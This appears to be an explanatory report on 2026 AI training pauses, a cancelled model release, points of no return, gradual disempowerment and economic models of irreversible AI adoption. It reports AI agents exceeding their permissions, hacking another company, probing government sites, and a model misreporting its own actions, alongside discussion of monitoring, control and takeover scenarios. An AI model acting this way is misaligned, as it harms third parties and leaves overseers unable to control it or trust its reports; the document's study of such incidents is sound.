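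Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its research systems more strongly, have people test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Work on customer products continued.

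OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Meanwhile, it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold in early September.

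The company wrote of "great cost" and delays to its research but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the agents it monitors. Losing two weeks also matters in a close race, since a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose about a sixth of its lead.

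In return, OpenAI expects to react much faster. Its system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this works as planned, OpenAI would go from detection to a decision in about an hour, compared with eight days or more in July. The plan also sets in advance who acts and when, which many other safety policies leave vague. An hour is still a long time for hundreds of agents that can share what they find, and the process starts only if the monitors notice the problem. OpenAI says it eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically.

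### Astra and the Critical threshold

A second reason to slow down came from Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release and that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.

The 2025 policy required a halt in development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes what followed as a slowdown. OpenAI introduced stricter security the same day and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet it. The policy's wording arguably allows this, since a company that specifies its safeguards immediately has little left to wait for. But a policy that required a halt led to only a partial pause, on terms that OpenAI set for itself.

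On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

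OpenAI had evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and added tempting targets to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the targets in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra attacked them in none. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

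These are large improvements, but they were reported by the company that wanted to release the model. OpenAI designed the first test around an incident it already understood, so the result is better evidence about a repeat of July than about new kinds of misbehaviour. The timing also shows a weakness in thresholds that depend on testing, because until 7 August OpenAI had been developing Astra without the full set of controls it then decided the model needed. Forecasting abilities before training, as METR advises, would have put those controls in place sooner if the forecasts were accurate enough.

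### Anthropic's pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training. In August, it said that it did not need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company credited its safeguards with preventing the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. About two weeks after its August statement, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work during the summer.

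Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* says Anthropic had reported three incidents in July involving models under test. In one, an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was supposed to have internet access. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

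Anthropic used the pause to introduce monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and to isolate its test environments better. Most training then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand or update the monitoring. Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers from product work to the broader security effort, and product teams stopped developing new features. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that those transfers began in April, so the July incidents cannot account for all of the lost product work.

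Pausing individual practice environments is more precise than stopping a whole training run. If a few environments teach or allow dangerous behaviour, the developer can remove them and train on the rest. But it has to know which ones they are, and OpenAI's experience in May and June shows that agents can misuse a service nobody had considered dangerous.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, welcomed both companies' pauses as a first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor, and outsiders have no good way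 to check how much of its work it has stopped.

### A second OpenAI pause

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. At the Department of Education, they found keys that let software request government data, though they collected only public information. In another case, agents took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online.

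Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The known harm was much smaller than at Hugging Face, yet OpenAI stopped training. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again as new problems appeared.

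The second pause suggests that the first was not a one-off gesture. Detection remained slow, since the incidents dated from the summer and the company was still reviewing them in late September. During those weeks OpenAI had restarted its largest training run and released GPT-6 Astra. As in August, the company both set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met it.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

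On 28 September, a few days into the second pause, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, it was also less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without asking the user, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

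*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence because they want an agent that finishes the job. In July, the same trait had kept the agents working on impossible tasks until they broke into another company.

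Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* says the company chose not to release the model. The next Astra model had a new number, which fits Zeff's account better.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease because other measurements looked good. The company later promised that faults such as deception could block a release on their own, and they appear to have done so with GPT-6.1 Astra. The public never used that model, so OpenAI had no past conversations to regret and did not disappoint users who had grown attached to it.

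Cancelling was also fairly easy for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month and two related models the week before, so customers already had something new. This decision would be harder for a company with an ageing product and a competitor's launch a week away.

Cancelling the release did not by itself delete or secure GPT-6.1 Astra's weights. Someone could still steal them, and unless OpenAI restricted internal use, staff could still run the model with access to the company's systems. The model was unfit for customers because it hid its actions and exceeded its permissions, and those faults are at least as worrying inside the company.

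OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited two to six weeks longer for a new version.

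## Losing the ability to turn back without a single decision

OpenAI's managers chose to pause training in 2026 and to cancel a release. People can also lose the ability to turn back without deciding to, through many small steps that each look easy to undo. A company that replaces its clerks with software can hire clerks again next year. If every company does the same for twenty years and nobody trains as a clerk, companies lose that option.

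### When it becomes too late to act

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should plan around the point of no return, not the date when an AI might take power, which discussions of AI risk often focus on. The point of no return is when the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly, and it could come years before any AI is in charge. Someone who expected a takeover in 2040 and began fifteen years of research in 2020 would finish in 2035, before the takeover but too late if the point of no return came in 2030.

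Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could be too late while people still seem to be in control:

- A developer has built an AI agent more capable than people and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to make such an agent safe. Other developers will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than safety methods. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
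- AI that is good at persuasion and little else has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects will not take the risk seriously.

In each example someone could still switch the machines off. What people lack is the time or the agreement to do it.

Kokotajlo draws on a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord about catastrophes that would end humanity's prospects. Ord advises focusing on when people can still act rather than when the disaster happens, and mentions climate change, whose effects arrive long after their causes.

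### Whether such a moment exists

A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's essay *The Date of AI Takeover* objected that influence over the future probably declines gradually. A historian could record the day of a takeover, but the point of no return depends on what one assumes people could have done, so there may be no particular event at which it all went wrong. On this view, a pessimist should think that most of the loss has already happened. People lost a little influence when OpenAI was founded, a little when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem in 1960, and a little when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. The essay mentions gradual loss only as a possibility to keep in mind, and the reader thought it should have been the main picture.

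Another reader defended the point of no return as a simplified model, using the film *Armageddon* as an example. A bomb can save the Earth only if it goes off early enough to make the asteroid miss, so a crew that planned around the date of impact would fail. Kokotajlo replied that the essay should have made clear that the baseline is the influence people have now. With that baseline, past losses do not count, and the point of no return comes when most of the remaining influence is gone. Kokotajlo also offered to call the idea a toy model in any revised version.

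That answers the point about the Greeks, but "most" has still not been given a number. Suppose influence means how far the best available plan could lower the chance of disaster, and it halves every two years. It then falls below 20 per cent of today's level after about 4.6 years and below 5 per cent after about 8.6, so choosing between these thresholds moves the date by four years. If influence collapses within a month, any sensible threshold gives nearly the same date. The critic therefore seems right about slow erosion, but a single date fairly describes a sudden loss. Kokotajlo's practical advice holds in both cases, because influence shrinks before the harm arrives.

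Announced points of no return are also hard to test. Nobody can measure influence directly, because that would require knowing the results of plans nobody tried. If someone names 2027 and nothing terrible has happened by 2030, believers can say the harm is still coming, or, if people avert the disaster, that the date was slightly wrong. Narrower claims are easier to check, for example that a hospital can no longer run a ward without its AI, or that no developer will stop unless its competitors do.

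### Dependence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else relies on it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. When the larger problems became clear, people had already built suburbs where they could not live without driving.

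Collingridge was concerned about a society's dependence on a technology. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds the danger that institutions will no longer need people. Governments depend on workers for taxes and on soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, and companies depend on employees and customers. This gives people influence even where they have no vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future run largely by AI to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less attentive to citizens. If AI did most of the work, people would lose the bargaining power needed to demand a reversal.

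The process can start before AI is able to do the work, when people and companies stop investing in skills they expect it to replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If students avoided radiology for this reason and hospitals cut training posts, they could reconsider the following year, but a new radiologist takes more than a decade to train, so the shortage would continue for years after they changed their minds.

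Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay an income to people who had lost their jobs. These people would still have money, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure whether this is happening. Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, so a large and lasting fall in that share would be a warning. Other proposed measures are the share of output produced by AI, how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. Kulveit and colleagues do not know at what level any of these would become dangerous, and list that as an open research question.

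A more direct test is to take AI away and see whether the work continues. METR (2026) came close to doing this by accident. In August 2025 it began an experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Participants listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. But more and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

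METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably explains some of the reluctance. The programmers had a median of ten years' experience and presumably could still work unaided, so the study is evidence of a strong preference, not of lost skill. But the preference grew quickly. In METR's previous study, in the first half of 2025, AI had made programmers about 19 per cent slower.

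The refusals also prevented METR from reliably measuring how much AI was helping, because the people and tasks it helped most were missing from the data. This makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, since dependence on a technology can make it harder to change and also limit what anyone can learn about its effects.

The withdrawals of 2026 are weak evidence about dependence on AI as a whole. GPT-4o's users protested, but they could switch to newer models, and Fable 5's users still had Opus 4.8. An organisation can give up one model fairly easily when another is available, without ever finding out whether it could manage without any.

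Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they believe people can still intervene. Their argument is about incentives and relies mainly on historical comparisons. It gives good reasons to look for dependence on AI, but cannot establish how extensive that dependence has become.

### Competition

A developer that withdraws its model or stops training leaves its competitors' models in place. Even if each developer can reverse all its own steps, reversing what the industry has done would take nearly all of them acting together.

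The same pressure affects the companies and governments that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a company insisting on close human oversight would lose business to one that let AI make decisions faster, and that states would fear falling behind militarily. Rules could restrain everyone, but the more profit a rule costs, the more reason companies have to get around it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the countries where people have given up the most control may end up with the strongest economies.

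If a developer resumed training or dropped a safeguard because a rival had moved ahead, that would be evidence that competition prevents reversal. Long periods of restraint while rivals continued would be evidence against it. The record of 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so competition does not make restraint impossible. But the pauses mostly lasted weeks, and no agreement obliged other companies to match them. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the month OpenAI had planned to launch Astra.

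*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, mainly because he worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A joint slowdown makes sense for a company that thinks stopping alone would achieve little. Asking for one also requires little of the company, because it can keep going until the others agree.

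Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers. That may be a good reason, since helping competitors move faster would add to the danger. But governments would need the same evidence to decide whether to slow the industry.

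### Acceleration

If AI speeds up AI research, each new model arrives sooner after the last, so people have less time to notice a fault in one generation before the next is in use. The technology also advances further during a six-month review.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR researchers, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including test scores and the computing power used in training. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests.

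| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's results the better guide.

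METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. It guesses, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that they might soon.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, better methods have to contribute three units, so that part of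 the work must go three times as fast. To allow for other assumptions, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives:

speed of finding methods ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research work. Faster progress also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that it would currently take ten times as much work. Anthropic employees informally put the figure at about 12 times. The calculation depends on simple assumptions, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

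If this is even roughly right, Anthropic has also come to depend on AI for its research. The company could stop using AI internally tomorrow, but it would have perhaps a tenth of its current research capacity, and Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could make up for that. A company in close competition is unlikely to accept such a loss on its own.

A separate METR study measures how long a task can be, in terms of the time a skilled person needs, before a model fails at it more than half the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities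 were still growing exponentially. At the original pace, the growth over a given delay is:

growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ 4)

If the trend continued, the tasks would be about three times as long in six months and eight times as long in a year. A regulator that spent a year investigating one model would publish findings about a system far behind the newest ones.

Developers may already be losing the ability to turn back if they discover a fault only after releasing a more capable model. This happened at OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra before it had finished investigating what its agents had done on government websites that summer.

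The acceleration took about a year to become widely known. In METR's data, the faster pace begins around October 2025. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version said the factor was plausibly already above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

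METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra notes that the company said in a securities filing in early November that it might soon meet its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra judged from METR's findings that it already had.

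Some of that delay was unavoidable because a change of pace becomes visible only after several new models. Specialists outside the company were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

There are good reasons to doubt that the pace will keep rising. Developers train models most easily on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and the measurements disproportionately use tasks of this kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Research requires this kind of judgment, for example in choosing which idea to pursue.

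Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models could handle, and 41 times for Google's. Even an error this large would delay the forecasts by only about 20 months for OpenAI, because 33 times is about five doublings, at four months each. The delay would be longer if, as Naam also finds, ability in real work is growing more slowly than the forecasts assume.

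A shortage of computing power for experiments may also limit progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from extra research work rules out the strongest claims about this limit, though it does not rule out a shortage later. Davidson considers runaway progress far from inevitable. Even if the pace of progress doubled and then held steady, people would have half as long to correct a mistake before the technology advanced by a given amount.

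### How countries gave up CFCs

People have reversed the spread of entrenched technologies before. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required cuts in CFC production. Later amendments required rich countries to end almost all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

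Substitutes made the treaty much easier to accept, because people could keep their refrigerators and change only the gas. Relatively few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which removed much of the advantage of refusing to join. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists could check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and then saw the emissions fall.

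The reversal was slow and incomplete. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, and nobody can collect them. In 2022 a scientific panel backed by the United Nations expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments later agreed to cut those as well.

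Some of the same conditions hold for AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they need large numbers of specialised chips, so governments could start with those companies and their chip supply. Safer models could replace dangerous ones for many purposes, so a reversal would not require giving up AI altogether. But a country that secretly trained a model would leave no trace in the air for foreign scientists to measure, and published weights would keep working after every factory and data centre had complied. Governments also had 13 years between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty, during which the chemistry of the ozone layer stayed the same.

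## What economic models say about acting now or waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about building on wild land and showed that it can be worth waiting for information before doing something irreversible. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The owner of a wild valley can build on it now or next year, but can't get the valley back after building. If the owner expects to know more next year, keeping the choice open has a value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

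### A two-period example

Suppose a developer can publish an AI model's weights this year or next year. Publishing now brings society a benefit of 10 units during the first year. Later benefits total 50 units if the model is safe, but if it is not, people misuse it and later losses total 40 units. The developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the model is safe.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
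|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 | 24 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish anyway | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 | 14 |
| Wait a year, find out, publish only if safe | 0.6 × 50 | 30 |

A developer that ignores the possibility of learning compares 24 with 14 and publishes at once. One that expects a reliable answer within the year compares 24 with 30 and waits. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two kinds of waiting, 30 − 14 = 16. In general:

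quasi-option value = E[max(publish, hold back)] − max(E[publish], E[hold back])

Here E is the expected value and max means the better of the two choices. In the first term the developer chooses after learning the truth, and in the second it chooses beforehand. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns a fact can always ignore it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this result holds even if no one dislikes risk. This difference is also mathematically the same as the value of postponing a business investment, which economists compare to an option to buy shares later at a fixed price.

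Publishing now is justified only if the gain from acting early exceeds the value of waiting. In the example, publishing a year early gains 10 and gives up 16, so the developer should wait. If the first year's benefit were 20, publishing now would be worth 34, and the developer should go ahead even though it could never take the weights back. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher making the same point, that irreversibility counts against a step but still has to be weighed against the benefits.

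The value of waiting also depends on how good the information is. Suppose a year of testing would catch only a share s of harmful models and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 14 + 16s, which exceeds the 24 from acting now only if s is above 0.625. If the tests would miss half of all harmful models, waiting is worth only 22, so the developer does better to act now. Perfect tests would raise the expected value from 24 to 30, so the developer should spend no more than 6 on them.

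### When waiting does not help

The argument for waiting assumes that the information will arrive without anyone taking the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Their example is research into whether wild plants have medical uses, which biologists can do while the forest is still standing. But a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, though it may learn enough from a few exploratory wells without developing the whole coast.

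People learn about AI models both by testing them before release and by seeing how they are used. Experts found GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into well-protected systems by testing it before release. But OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, and no laboratory test would have shown how attached some people would become to the model. Before deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer can learn from its use by releasing it in stages.

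The case for waiting is also weaker if waiting causes irreversible losses of its own. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it is meant to prevent. If criminals steal data through a software flaw that defenders would have found with the published model, the theft cannot be undone. If a hospital waits a year for a tool that would have caught some cancers earlier, some patients who would have lived will die. In the example, waiting is worth 30 minus any such losses, so it remains the better plan only if they total less than 6.

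### Gans: learning by using AI

Economists have since applied these ideas to AI. In March 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubted that a pause would teach people what they needed to know. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines what society should do if people can discover AI's harms only by using it.

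The model has two periods. In each, a single decision-maker chooses how much AI society uses, from none (0) to the maximum (1). Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 5. AI is harmful with probability μ. Gains and losses in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the amount of use, so full use makes discovery certain.

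Without any learning, society should use AI only if the benefit exceeds the expected damage, 1 > 5μ, which means a μ below 0.2.

Now suppose people can learn and can also stop. If they use AI fully in the first period, they know the truth by the second. They then continue if AI is harmless, which has probability 1 − μ, and otherwise stop:

value of full use = (1 − 5μ) + 0.9 × (1 − μ)

This is positive when μ is below 1.9 ÷ 5.9, or about 0.32. When μ is between 0.2 and 0.32, society expects to lose in the first period but to gain more later from what it learns. If μ is 0.3, for example, the expected loss is 0.5 and the later gain is worth 0.63. Partial use is never the best choice here, because once a trial is large enough to affect the later decision, making it larger always adds to its value.

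The calculation changes if people cannot reduce their use of AI once they have started. Call the amount of use in the first period x. If people discover no harm, they go on to full use in the second period. If they do discover harm, they can only avoid expanding further:

value = x(1 − 5μ) + 0.9(1 − 5μ) + μx × (1 − x) × 3.6

The first term is the expected value of the first period. The second is what full use in the second period would be worth if nobody learned anything. The third is the gain from learning. With probability μx, people discover harm in time to avoid the remaining 1 − x of use, and each unit avoided saves 5 − 1 = 4, which is worth 3.6 after discounting. A larger trial makes discovery more likely but leaves less to save. The value is greatest at:

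x = ½ + (1 − 5μ) ÷ 7.2μ

This gives full use up to μ = 1 ÷ 8.6, or about 0.12. Above that, the best amount of use falls steadily, reaching one half at μ = 0.2. Once μ reaches about 0.23, a partial trial is no better than never using AI, which is worth zero. The best amount then drops straight from 41 per cent to zero, because a smaller trial would reveal too little to justify a permanent commitment.

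| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use if nobody can learn | If people learn by use and can stop | If people learn by use and cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 15% | Full | Full | 73% |
| 22% | None | Full | 44% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |
| 35% | None | None | None |

The limits of 0.32 in the reversible case and 0.23 in the irreversible case follow from the model's value functions. Two formulas printed in the January 2024 draft don't follow from those functions, and would raise the limits to 0.46 and 0.27. Gans published the final version in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

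The last column shows that irreversibility isn't always a reason to use AI less. At 15 per cent, someone who would otherwise have gone ahead fully should hold back a little, but at 22 per cent, someone who would otherwise have refused should try AI on a limited scale, because the trial might show that it is safe.

In the same example, with μ at 0.2, the best plan is worth 0.72 if people can stop using the technology and 0.18 if they cannot. Being able to stop makes the technology four times as valuable, which is a good reason to pay for things that make withdrawal possible, such as keeping an older system running or training staff to work without AI.

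In this model, "reversible" means only that people can stop using AI, and the damage from the first period remains. That describes a hosted AI system fairly well. Published weights are closer to the irreversible case, though a developer cannot run a partial trial by publishing 41 per cent of a file. Such a trial makes more sense for a government deciding how many schools or hospitals should come to rely on AI.

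Gans's assumption about learning is most plausible where harm depends on how people respond to AI. A chatbot might discourage students by making coursework easy to fake, or help them by tutoring each one patiently. A short experiment could detect the first effect and miss the second, which takes longer to appear. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's study, lists misinformation and lost jobs as other harms that are hard to assess without real use.

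It is less plausible that the discovery of harms keeps pace with use. OpenAI was slow to notice distress among GPT-4o's users, despite their huge number. Widespread use produces useful evidence only if somebody is looking for it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. Such experiments would also be easier to watch closely.

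### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, assumes the opposite. In its model, people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning".

In Gans's example, the best amount of early use depends on whether harm can be found without it. People cannot stop using AI once they start, and the chance that it is harmful is 15 per cent. If only use can reveal the harm, the best first-period use is 73 per cent. If a laboratory would certainly find any harm by the end of the first period, the best first-period use is zero. Waiting is worth 0.77 with such a laboratory, while the best trial without one is worth 0.51.

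Acemoglu and Lensman apply the idea to a whole economy, in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will eventually lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. When that happens, some sectors can go back to the old technology and others cannot. Before the disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology only if:

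extra output now > μ × λ × η × lifetime loss if it cannot switch back

In this formula, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, λ is the chance per year that it arrives, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ a little, and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so more sectors pass the test over time.

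In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming, μ, starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot switch back. The yearly damage in a sector is between one and five times its output. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully. A few years without an accident are weak evidence of safety, because by the paper's formula for updating beliefs, the chance that a disaster is still to come takes 20 years without one to fall to about 8 per cent and 40 years to fall to about 3 per cent.

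If the new technology improves faster, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years, because the damage grows with the technology's power and a sector that cannot switch back loses more. Delay also matters less, because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future. This result applies only where the damage would exceed the output. Where the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

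The numbers 40 and 60 are illustrations, and some of the delay comes from an assumption unrelated to danger. Acemoglu and Lensman set the two technologies equal at the start, so switching gains nothing at first. Under their formula, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years in the first case and 9 in the second. AI that already does valuable work would justify an earlier start. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the uncertainty about the true values as huge.

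The more durable finding is that private companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. If AI-made disinformation is profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy, the company has a strong incentive to adopt first. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector, but it would need to know a great deal about the damage in each one. It could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until more is known.

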